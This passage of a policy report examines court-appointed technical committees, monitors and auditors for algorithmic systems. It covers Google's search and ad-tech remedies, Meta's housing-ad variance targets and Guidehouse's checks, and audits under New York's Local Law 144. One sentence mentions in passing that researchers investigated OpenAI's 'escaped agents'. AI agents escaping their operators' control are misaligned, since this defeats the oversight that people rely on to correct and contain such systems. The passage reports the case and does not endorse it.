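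The committee's tasks include recommending security standards for the companies that receive data, auditing those companies, helping to write their licences and investigating complaints about Google. It also comes close to overseeing an algorithm continuously, because Google will have to give it and the plaintiffs periodic reports on certain changes to the auction that selects its search advertisements. For each change, Google must either show what it told the public or explain why it did not need to tell them. Customers who rent language models from companies that alter them without notice get no comparable reports.

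The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) and later filings give these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2026 | The court appoints the first three members |
| 3 February | The judgment takes effect |
| 30 March | The three members have signed the agreements they need to start work |
| 14 April | Google supplies a first draft of the source-code agreement |
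| 28 April | The members confirm that Google's first payment has arrived |
| 1 May | The three members name their choices for the other two places |
| 4 May | The plaintiffs file their first report |
| 14 July | At a hearing, members ask for protection for their staff and clearer employment rules |
| 14 August | Both sides propose terms on testimony and later employment |
| Late October | Google objects to the enforcers' proposed measures |
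| Late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 | The earliest that competitors were likely to receive data |

**Selection.** The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, who chairs the committee. A group of states led by Colorado chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose John Abowd, an economist at Cornell University. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*, these three picked Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor who studies online markets and auctions, and CJ Saretto, the chief technology officer of a legal services company. Google did not oppose either choice. Because Google chose one of the five members, it cannot easily dismiss the whole committee as partisan, but its nominee cannot block the other four.

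**Conflicts of interest.** Committee members and staff may not work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards, unless the court approves. Competitors include any company that offers, or might offer, a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product mainly for answering questions. Because this definition left people unsure where they could work next, the Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) proposed a list of eleven companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The committee would add to the list any company that applied for Google's data. Someone leaving for an unlisted competitor would give notice, and either side would have five business days to object. The restriction makes it harder for a company to reward a helpful expert with a job, but it probably also discourages good AI engineers from joining, since it rules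 out many of their most likely employers for a year.

Google pays all the committee's expenses, including salaries, equipment and legal costs. The judgment limits Google's influence by having the plaintiffs approve new staff and the budget, while Google receives notice of the hiring and a copy of the budget. Even so, the first payment took 20 days to arrive, and in May the two sides were still discussing how much detail the committee had to supply with each request for money. Arnao and colleagues recommend a predictable annual budget, because the work could stall if Google had to approve each expense.

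**Agreements.** The members had to sign contracts covering their services, confidentiality and indemnity (protection against the cost of lawsuits over their work) before starting. Negotiations lasted from January to the end of March. The agreement on source code and algorithms was still a draft in May, when the plaintiffs called it "imperative" for examining the advertising auction. Licence templates for syndication were originally due in early April, 60 days after the judgment took effect. The court postponed the deadline until 60 days after the last two members' appointment, in July at the earliest.

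A judge could avoid some of this delay by settling the confidentiality and source-code terms before the judgment takes effect and attaching them to it. The usefulness of an expert's access depends on these terms, as the *Pickett* case showed.

The committee needs a plan for protecting the information it collects. On 2 April the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request for Google's recommendations, a list of relevant laws and an interview with a knowledgeable employee. According to the plaintiffs, Google had supplied none of these by 4 May. Google responded faster to the committee's formal demand for Google's syndication contracts, producing documents four days later. The plaintiffs also caused a delay by rejecting Google's first choice of compliance officer, the employee in charge of its antitrust compliance, and not approving a second candidate until 26 March.

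A harder dispute concerned information from other companies. To qualify for Google's data, a competitor has to show the enforcers how it plans to compete. The Justice Department proposed letting Google see competitors' confidential material only where it appeared in the committee's final written recommendations, and allowing limited requests for more. An executive of the search engine DuckDuckGo warned that Google might otherwise see DuckDuckGo's business plans. Google replied that it could not fairly contest a recommendation without the evidence behind it. Both concerns are reasonable. Chris May (2026), in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, reports that Mehta said at a hearing on 23 June that Google deserved more information about the committee, and predicted that the court could resolve future disputes "very quickly".

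**Testimony.** The judgment exempts committee members from having to testify about it, but does not mention their staff. On 14 August both sides proposed extending the protection to staff for work done as part of the committee's duties, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Under the proposal, staff who had to testify about something else could not disclose the committee's deliberations or analysis. This would let staff speak more freely inside the committee and keep them from being drawn into other lawsuits, but a competitor or user who sued Google separately could not make them testify about what they found.

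The plaintiffs, with the committee's input, had to report to the court within 90 days and must report again whenever the court orders it. Google has a broad right to object to what the plaintiffs and the committee do. Judge Mehta granted this right because both sides wanted it, though he was wary of having to rule on every detail and sceptical of their promise to bring him only the important disputes.

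Google (2025) argued in a brief before the final judgment that the plaintiffs' proposal for unlimited compliance reports, interviews and document requests was unreasonable. It also wanted to confine the committee to narrowly technical work, but Mehta pointed out that Microsoft's committee had similarly broad functions. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in late October 2026 Google told the court that the enforcers were demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond the court's remedies order. A defendant is entitled to resist demands that a judgment does not support, but because this judgment has a fixed term, Google benefits from a long dispute even when it loses.

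Google has also appealed against the original verdict. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Mehta refused to suspend the preparations during the appeal. However, the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. If the appeal court overturns the verdict, the committee will have no judgment to enforce.

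### Checking before the harm occurs

The plaintiffs and Google also disagreed about how to supervise the companies that receive the data. The plaintiffs wanted to audit a company when they had grounds for suspicion, while Google wanted every company to prove each year that it still qualified. Mehta agreed with Google, because "audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight". By the time anyone had reason to start an audit, a dishonest company might already have misused the data.

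Mehta's reasoning applies to other systems that can do irreversible harm. Nobody can recall private search records once they have leaked, whereas a lender can reconsider a loan that its software wrongly refused. Mehta also kept the regular security audits, because an annual check would not catch a leak that happened the day after the company passed it.

In Europe, competitors that license Google's search data from January 2027 will have to pass external audits too. DuckDuckGo complains that no outsider will check the figures Google reports on its own costs and its filtering of the data (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in cheap and complete data, but an audit of the companies that receive the data would not reveal whether Google had filtered out too much. The American committee is better placed because it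 can demand information from Google as well as audit the recipients.

### The monitor in the advertising case

Google lost a separate case in Virginia over the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. Publishers use one Google program to offer space, and a Google exchange runs auctions for it. The court found that Google illegally tied the two together. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell the exchange and instead ordered the company to change its conduct. Google must connect its products to those of competitors, share data with them and stop favouring itself in certain bids. It also agreed to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

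An outsider cannot easily tell whether Google obeys the court, because that depends on how its software treats millions of bids. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, describes a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee. The News International's *US Judge rejects Google Ad tech breakup, orders open auctions* (2026) reports that Google must appoint an "internal compliance monitor". The two accounts may describe different posts, since the search judgment provides for both an outside committee and a compliance officer inside Google. The difference matters because an employee can see problems early but depends on the company for salary and promotion.

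Google (2025) had itself proposed a trustee, acceptable to both sides, to monitor it for three years. The plaintiffs wanted the judgment to last fifteen years, and Brinkema chose six. She rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation, which Montoya calls a huge loss. Montoya works for a group that campaigns against monopolies, but the concern is sound, because a publisher that depends on Google for income may hesitate to complain, and a monitor learns much from complaints.

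The order gave both sides 30 days to jointly file a proposed final judgment, according to PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department might still challenge the refusal to break up the business.

Digiday argues that a market that changes too fast for anyone to predict three years ahead also changes too fast for a monitor to police in real time. That is a good objection to a monitor who waits for complaints and investigates each one. But a monitor with continuous access to auction records could run the same comparison every day, such as checking whether otherwise similar bids reach Google's exchange and a competitor's on equal terms. The monitor would look for a persistent difference and would not need to judge each auction before the next began.

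### Access, delay and independence

These committees can get far more access than most auditors do. Microsoft's committee had people on site for years, while the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents had six days. A committee can also return to a question after an update, and it can turn to the court if the company refuses to answer.

Getting that far takes a long time. The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020, so even on the most hopeful schedule competitors would have waited about six years for data. An automated system can make many decisions in that time. Judges can sometimes order temporary measures before a trial, but the plaintiff must first persuade them that the case is strong and the harm urgent, often without the evidence that an expert examination would supply.

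A large committee is also expensive. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, a staff of 40, the size of Microsoft's committee in 2006, would cost $10 million a year. Google can easily afford that, but a county benefits office cannot. For a smaller system, a judge could appoint one master with a few part-time engineers and limit their work to a handful of tests, repeated after every update.

The committee is independent of Google but depends on the plaintiffs, who approve its staff, budget and plan of work. If a new administration lost interest in the case, the committee might go on finding violations that the Justice Department did not pursue, although having the states as plaintiffs too gives some protection. Experts may also come to see things as the company does after years of working with its engineers, and a one-year employment ban does little to prevent that.

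Arnao and colleagues expect Google to exploit unclear rules and to offer designs that comply formally but work badly, as they say it has done in Europe. Some contributors come from DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, which compete with Google, so the group is not neutral. Their proposals are sensible even if Google behaves well. They want regular figures on how long competitors wait for access, how much data they receive and how quickly it arrives. They also want the committee to test Google's arrangements before adopting them, and to treat any dispute that lasts more than 30 days as a probable sign of trouble. These measures would alert the committee to problems early, without requiring it to prove bad faith.

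Finally, much of what a committee learns stays secret. The public can read the plaintiffs' reports to the court, but the first one mostly described contracts and appointments. Some secrecy is unavoidable when experts handle source code and competitors' plans. A judgment could still require the committee to publish its test methods and overall results, except for details that would reveal a trade secret or help someone cheat.

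### Harms other than lost competition

Both Google cases concern competition, as the Microsoft case did, which makes some of the committee's work easier. Google's competitors employ engineers, know what data they should receive and lose money if it is poor, so they will notice and report many failures. Benefits claimants often cannot do this, so experts supervising a benefits system would have to draw their own random sample of decisions, including approvals and refusals that nobody had challenged.

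Experts checking a lending model would also need a different kind of test. Microsoft's committee could write software from the documents and see whether it worked with Windows, but whether a lending model discriminates depends on the measure. The judge should choose the measure in the order, after hearing both sides, because the choice is partly a legal question. If the judge only orders the experts to make sure that the model is "fair", they will have to decide what the law requires, which is close to what the appeal court stopped Lessig from doing.

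Google's committee mainly has to protect source code, business plans and search records, but a committee for a lender or hospital would need sensitive personal records. It should probably therefore work on the operator's premises and take away only its results.

Most of the practical arrangements from the Microsoft case can also be used for algorithmic systems. Each side can nominate an expert, the defendant can pay while someone else controls the budget, and the experts can agree not to work for the defendant afterwards. The court can require notice of every significant update and set deadlines for correcting faults. It can also extend the supervision if the work runs late, as it did with Microsoft.

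However, a court order normally has to match the violation the plaintiffs proved. If they proved only that a benefits program unlawfully denied benefits to disabled people, the judge could not simply tell a master to look for every other fault in it. If the program was also accusing honest claimants of fraud, someone would probably have to bring another case before the master could examine that. The parties can agree to broader supervision in a settlement, even without a trial, as Meta did when it accepted an outside reviewer for its advertising system.

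## Settlements with an independent reviewer

The Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in June 2022 over how it decided who saw housing advertisements. The two sides announced a settlement at once, and a federal court in New York approved it on 27 June. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, a trivial sum for the company, which Reuters (2022) described as the highest penalty the law allowed. The settlement's more demanding terms required Meta to change its advertising system and report every four months on whether the change was meeting numerical targets.

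Meta's 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, had shown why measuring results mattered. Meta agreed to limit the traits advertisers could use to target housing advertisements. It also had a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and it replaced this with a version called Special Ad Audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside audit that found demographic bias in both the original tool and its replacement despite the settlement. The 2022 settlement made Meta stop using Special Ad Audience for housing, and also covered who actually saw the advertisements.

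### How the skew arose and what Meta changed

An advertiser might ask Meta to show an ad for a flat to adults in Chicago, but few advertisers can pay to reach everyone who qualifies, so Meta's software chooses which of those people see the ad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the government alleged that this software used information related to sex and race to predict which ads would interest which users. As a result, the people who saw a housing ad differed by sex and race from those eligible to see it, even if the advertiser did not intend to discriminate.

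The choice takes place in an auction. Whenever Meta has space to fill, it ranks the competing advertisements by

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. If the software predicts that women will click on an advertisement more often than men, the advertisement will win more auctions to be shown to women.

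Meta's remedy, the Variance Reduction System, periodically compares a housing advertisement's audience so far with the people eligible to see it, then raises or lowers the bid for later users to narrow the gap. For example, if the estimated action rate is 3 per cent for women and 2 per cent for men, raising the bid for men by half would cancel the difference. The system cannot make this adjustment directly because it does not receive each user's sex or race. Instead, it uses a numerical summary of the user to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the audience closer to the target.

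### Variance and coverage

The settlement measures success in impressions, meaning single displays of an advertisement. Variance is the gap between two distributions of impressions by sex or by race. The baseline distribution covers all advertisements on Meta that the eligible users were shown in the previous 30 days, and the other covers only the housing advertisement. The variance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares in the two distributions.

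Suppose that the baseline is 60 per cent white, 15 per cent black, 15 per cent Hispanic and 10 per cent other, and that the advertisement's own impressions are 70, 8, 12 and 10 per cent. The variance is

½ × (|60 − 70| + |15 − 8| + |15 − 12| + |10 − 10|) = 10 per cent

In other words, a tenth of the impressions would have to move from white users to black and Hispanic users to match the baseline.

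Coverage is the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a threshold. The agreement set thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent, so this advertisement would meet the 10 per cent threshold but not the 5 per cent one. If 838 of every 1,000 advertisements had a variance of 10 per cent or less, coverage at that threshold would be 83.8 per cent.

These definitions are clear and easy to check, but they allow large losses for small groups. In the example, black users received 8 per cent of the impressions instead of 15, while white users received more than their expected share. Dividing each group's actual share by its baseline share and comparing the results, as for an impact ratio, gives black users a figure of only 0.46. A group with 10 per cent of the baseline could receive no impressions, and the advertisement could still pass at the 10 per cent threshold. Coverage also does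 not measure how badly the remaining advertisements fail.

### Estimating race and adding noise

Meta uses the sex that people state in their profiles, but it does not record their race, so it estimates race by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that combines a person's surname with where they live. Suppose people with a certain surname are equally likely to be black or white, and a certain area contains three times as large a share of the country's black population as of its white population. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75 per cent chance of being black. Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability reaches 50 per cent.

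A higher cut-off makes the estimates more accurate but leaves more people without an estimate. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's results, tested a 60 per cent cut-off on invented data. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, coverage rose from 78.6 to 80.5 per cent at the 10 per cent threshold but fell from 54.1 to 52.2 per cent at the 5 per cent threshold. Guidehouse accepted Meta's cut-off because it was common practice. Imana and colleagues warn that errors in such estimates can make disparities look smaller than they are, because each estimated group may include members of other groups.

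Meta also adds random noise to the totals for each racial group so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. This technique, called differential privacy, makes the measurement less precise. If an advertisement's audience matched the baseline exactly, its variance would be zero, and noise could only raise the measured variance. When the true variance is large, noise is about as likely to lower the measured variance as to raise it.

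The effect of noise on coverage depends on how many advertisements are close to a threshold. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) describes a test on invented data in which noise cut coverage at the 5 per cent threshold from 54.2 to 32.9 per cent. About 31 per cent of those advertisements had a variance within one point of the threshold, so a little noise was enough to push many of them over it. In a later test on different invented data, noise raised coverage by about half a point. But when Meta measured one advertisement 30 times from the same underlying data, its variance ranged from 3.1 to 14.1 per cent. Coverage across thousands of advertisements may therefore be fairly reliable even though the figure for a single advertisement is not.

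In Meta's real data for the summer of 2024, more advertisements were just below each threshold than just above it. Guidehouse concluded that the noise had probably not inflated coverage. However, Meta sets a small count to zero when noise would make it negative, which can lower the variance of advertisements with few impressions. Guidehouse considered this normal practice and did not estimate its effect on the real results.

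### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays the firm. Guidehouse describes itself as an independent third party, but its work is closer to a second-party audit in which the government can veto the choice of auditor.

Every four months, Meta sent the firm a file with one row for each housing advertisement that had received at least 300 impressions. Each row gave the baseline and actual impressions for each group. Guidehouse used these totals to recalculate every variance and then the coverage. It published its first report in June 2023 and others in October 2023, March 2024, June 2024 and October 2024. The tables show coverage as a percentage, with the target in brackets.

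Advertisements with at least 300 impressions:

| Period | Sex, variance ≤10% | Sex, variance ≤5% | Race, variance ≤10% | Race, variance ≤5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 87.6 (80.6) | 78.1 (68.5) | 75.6 (69.7) | 52.1 (48.5) |
| May–August 2023 | 93.5 (84.8) | 86.7 (73.4) | 80.1 (74.0) | 57.6 (52.6) |
| September–December 2023 | 93.8 (90.2) | 83.8 (78.3) | 81.3 (80.1) | 58.8 (56.8) |
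| January–April 2024 | 94.2 (90.2) | 84.2 (78.3) | 81.4 (80.1) | 59.5 (56.8) |
| May–August 2024 | 93.7 (90.2) | 86.3 (78.3) | 83.8 (80.1) | 64.0 (56.8) |

Advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Period | Sex, variance ≤10% | Sex, variance ≤5% | Race, variance ≤10% | Race, variance ≤5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 89.7 (82.6) | 81.6 (73.2) | 77.2 (72.2) | 56.7 (54.3) |
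| May–August 2023 | 94.5 (87.2) | 89.1 (79.1) | 81.0 (76.1) | 61.6 (57.5) |
| September–December 2023 | 94.8 (91.7) | 86.9 (84.5) | 82.3 (81.0) | 63.4 (61.0) |
| January–April 2024 | 95.5 (91.7) | 87.5 (84.5) | 82.9 (81.0) | 64.3 (61.0) |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1 (91.7) | 89.0 (84.5) | 85.5 (81.0) | 68.8 (61.0) |

Meta met all eight targets in all five periods. By August 2023 it had reached the final targets, which did not apply until the end of that year, though it met the one for race at the 10 per cent threshold with no margin. The agreement kept the targets at the same level until it expired. In the summer of 2024, 36 per cent of advertisements with at least 300 impressions still had a racial variance above 5 per cent, and 16 per cent had one above 10 per cent. Targets that rose with performance would have given Meta a reason to reduce those shares further.

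Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to one decimal place in all 40 comparisons. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the impression counts behind it, because Guidehouse did not receive records of individual users or impressions. It checked Meta's method on invented data. For the fifth report, it created 10 million users and 10,000 advertisements, had Meta process them, and compared the results with its own.

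The checks revealed faults in the measurement. Meta estimates each baseline from a sample of eligible users, normally 6,000. Questions about one of Guidehouse's tests led Meta to discover that its sampling software was returning too few people. In late 2023, about one in ten samples contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. According to the fourth report, Meta had also left out some housing advertisements that belonged to another category as well, such as credit.

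Guidehouse usually dealt with such faults by assuming the worst. In the fifth report, it recalculated coverage after counting every advertisement with doubtful data as a failure. The smallest margin above a target shrank only slightly, as coverage for race at the 10 per cent threshold fell from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent against a target of 80.1. Its standard for sample size was looser: it considered 385 people enough because the margin of error would be five percentage points, but that is as wide as the stricter threshold. Most samples, however, were close to the full size of 6,000, which has a margin of about 1.3 points.

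The settlement seems to have allowed a deeper review. The Justice Department announced that Meta had to give Guidehouse any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would resolve disputes over access. But Imana and colleagues point out that the firm worked without Meta's internal data, ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs. They also say that Meta did not tell the reviewer how much noise it added, although Guidehouse states that the January 2023 agreement defines those settings. A technical committee like Microsoft's could have examined the live system.

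The court's supervision was due to last until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta's duties under the settlement to report and to keep the Variance Reduction System running ended on that date. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the Meta lawsuit, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. Under the settlement's timetable, Meta owed reports on five more full periods by the spring of 2026.

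### Testing the remedy from outside

Anyone who can buy advertisements on Meta can still test its Variance Reduction System. Imana and colleagues did so while the settlement was in force, by running each advertisement twice, once with the system on and once with it off. Meta switches the system on when an advertiser declares that an advertisement is for housing. Meta might have rejected a real housing advertisement that was left undeclared, so the researchers used non-housing advertisements and declared one copy of each as housing.

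The researchers used six advertisements: one for a hair product aimed at black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which give each person's race and sex. Because Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people it reaches, they chose only black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others, so that they could infer race from location. They ran a pair of copies of each advertisement on three different audiences, separately for race and sex, for a total of 36 pairs.

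The system reduced racial variance from above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs that tested race to below 10 per cent in all of them, and below 5 per cent in 15. For sex, the variance was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct.

The baseline is the weakest point in the design. The researchers could not see Meta's, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that ran with the system on, and those advertisements were bound to look fairly close to their own average. The estimate does have some independent support. It put the black share at 42 per cent, and a check of how many of the chosen voters Meta had matched to accounts gave 43 per cent. The two copies also had to run on separate audiences to avoid competing with each other, and competition from other advertisers may have differed between them.

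With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. In four of the six pairs of advertisements for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. This is known as levelling down, where the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing. Six pairs of hair-product advertisements are weak evidence about housing, but none of the settlement's targets would have revealed the problem.

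Imana and colleagues identify two other things that the targets don't capture. The first is how many people see an advertisement, because the targets are based on impressions. If an advertisement for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions. With an equal baseline, the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the advertisement.

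The other is that every advertisement counts equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could in theory meet the targets by improving only the small advertisements. To see how much this might matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race at the 10 per cent threshold allows 19 per cent of the larger advertisements to fail. If those were the largest 19 per cent of the sample, they would account for 79 per cent of all impressions.

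There is no evidence that Meta neglected larger advertisements. Its coverage was in fact consistently higher for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for all those with at least 300. But that comparison is weak evidence about campaigns with a million impressions. Guidehouse could have settled the matter by using the file it already had to calculate coverage separately for the largest advertisements.

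Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers declared the hair advertisement as each type in turn. When it was declared as a housing advertisement, its audience was about 43 to 44 per cent black. When it was declared as a job or credit advertisement, its audience was 55 to 60 per cent black, not much below the 60 to 65 per cent it reached with the system off. This comparison used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that much of the system's effect on housing advertisements came from the numerical targets.

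The higher cost was avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, for white men, white women, black men and black women. In the great majority of cases, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, and more cheaply. The settlement bars housing advertisers from targeting by race or sex, so Meta would have to divide the money for them. Openly allocating budgets by race might be harder to defend in court than adjusting bids, and an equal budget does not guarantee equal impressions. Still, the experiment shows that a reviewer who tested alternatives could have told the court something useful.

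### Upstart and Rite Aid

The monitor of the lender Upstart did test alternatives, because it could work with the lending model, while Meta's reviewer, Guidehouse, had no comparable access to Meta's system. But no court judgment backed Upstart's agreement, and the parties had not agreed in advance how much accuracy the company should give up for a smaller gap, so Upstart could reject the monitor's proposal. If Meta had missed a target, by contrast, the Justice Department could have gone to a judge with an exact number.

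The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was stricter with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that the company's facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were especially likely for women and for black, Latino and Asian people. The December 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

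A ban is much easier to supervise than a variance target, because an inspector only has to check whether the system is running. It also protects customers at once, whereas Meta had most of a year to reach its final targets. A ban suits a system that a business can do without. A shop can watch for thieves in other ways, but Meta cannot sell advertising without some way to decide who sees it, so the Justice Department could only require a better method and a way of measuring it.

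### What enforcers need from researchers

Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, reviewed 15 American enforcement actions, including those against Meta and Rite Aid. They searched legal databases and government websites up to May 2025 for lawsuits, settlements and complaints to regulators about discrimination by real systems. The collection is small and probably incomplete, because many settlements and lower-court cases never appear in such databases. Some of the allegations also remain unproved. The review is more useful for understanding the difficulties investigators face than for estimating how often systems discriminate.

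The review identifies five subjects on which investigators need more help from research:

- finding an alternative algorithm that is equally accurate and less discriminatory
- tracing bias that passes from one algorithm or stage of a decision to the next
- measuring disparate impact in a way that fits the law
- investigating a system when its operator controls the information
- testing for discrimination when nobody has recorded people's race or other protected traits.

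The Meta case involved most of these difficulties. The company had to estimate race from surnames, the reviewer relied on Meta's totals, and a less costly remedy became known only because university researchers bought advertisements to look for one. Chien and colleagues say that much academic work on fairness would not have helped, because it focuses on mathematical definitions that often do not match legal standards. For example, they say computer scientists often treat the four-fifths rule as the legal test for disparate impact, although the EEOC calls it a rule of thumb.

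Some cases can be investigated without new research. The EEOC alleged that recruiting software at iTutor, a tutoring company, automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An investigator could look for a rule like that by submitting the same application with different birth dates. Cases like Meta's are harder because nobody wrote a discriminatory rule, and the skew appears only in the combined results of many predictions.

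At least six of the 15 actions ended in settlements. Settling usually brings a remedy sooner than a trial would, but it means no judge rules on how to measure the harm. The court in the Meta case adopted the targets the two sides had negotiated, without deciding whether a 10 per cent variance is compatible with the Fair Housing Act. The next regulator to sue an advertising platform will have to negotiate that figure again, probably with a company that knows more about its own system than the regulator does.

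## Laws and regulators that require regular checks

A settlement binds only the company that was sued, but legislators can require everyone who runs a certain kind of system to have it checked regularly, even if no one has complained. New York City did this for hiring software in 2021, the European Union for the largest online platforms in 2022, and Illinois for the biggest AI developers in 2026. Researchers have studied the New York law most closely. Its record is poor, mainly because employers decide whether it applies to them and the city has rarely checked their decisions.

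### What the laws require

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in New York City unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines large enough to fall under its strictest rules. The table draws on the Act and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the agency that enforces the New York law.

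| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Using a covered tool to assess applicants or candidates for promotion | Having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Scope | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together | The platform's obligations under the Act and its commitments under codes of conduct |
| Auditor | Anyone independent of the employer and the vendor; no official approval needed | An independent organisation with proven expertise |
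| Payer | Usually the employer or the vendor | The platform |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every year |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | The report, without confidential material |
| Duty after a bad result | None under this law | Carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why not, within a month |
| Penalty for breaking the law | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |

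Unlike the New York law, which prescribes the auditor's calculations, Article 37 requires an opinion. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and that any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations and a timetable. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", a financial auditing term for high confidence without a guarantee.

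*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists three risks that auditors were to consider under the draft European rules. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind will break the rules, control risk is the chance that the platform's safeguards will not prevent the violation, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor will miss it. The New York figures are easier to compare between companies, but they cover much less.

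According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The law was signed in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors sooner, by 31 December, under a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

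### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. The city's rules limit this to employers who rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same program. One gives the program's score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each, so that employer needs an audit. The other needs no audit because it gives the score and the interview equal weight. Applicants cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell which employer needs an audit.

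*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

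Nobody can calculate a rate of law-breaking from these figures, because an employer without a report may use no such software, may consider its software exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report somewhere hard to find. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

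The sample came mostly from employers of Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants, but the researchers included employers they already knew had posted audits, which would have raised the count.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more audits in a longer search for *Auditing the Audits*. After hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports by November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. These covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the only public record of the earlier results.

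An employer may also have a financial reason to break the law. Publishing a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, even though the ratio itself does not violate Local Law 144. At $1,500 a day, a continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also mentions an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

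Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that the Cornell project collected were below 0.8, but some of the auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits they collected. The Cornell and Gerchick figures conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53 per cent if even one of them is below 0.8. Employers chose which audits to make public, so neither collection can show how biased hiring software is in general.

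### What a lawful audit can miss

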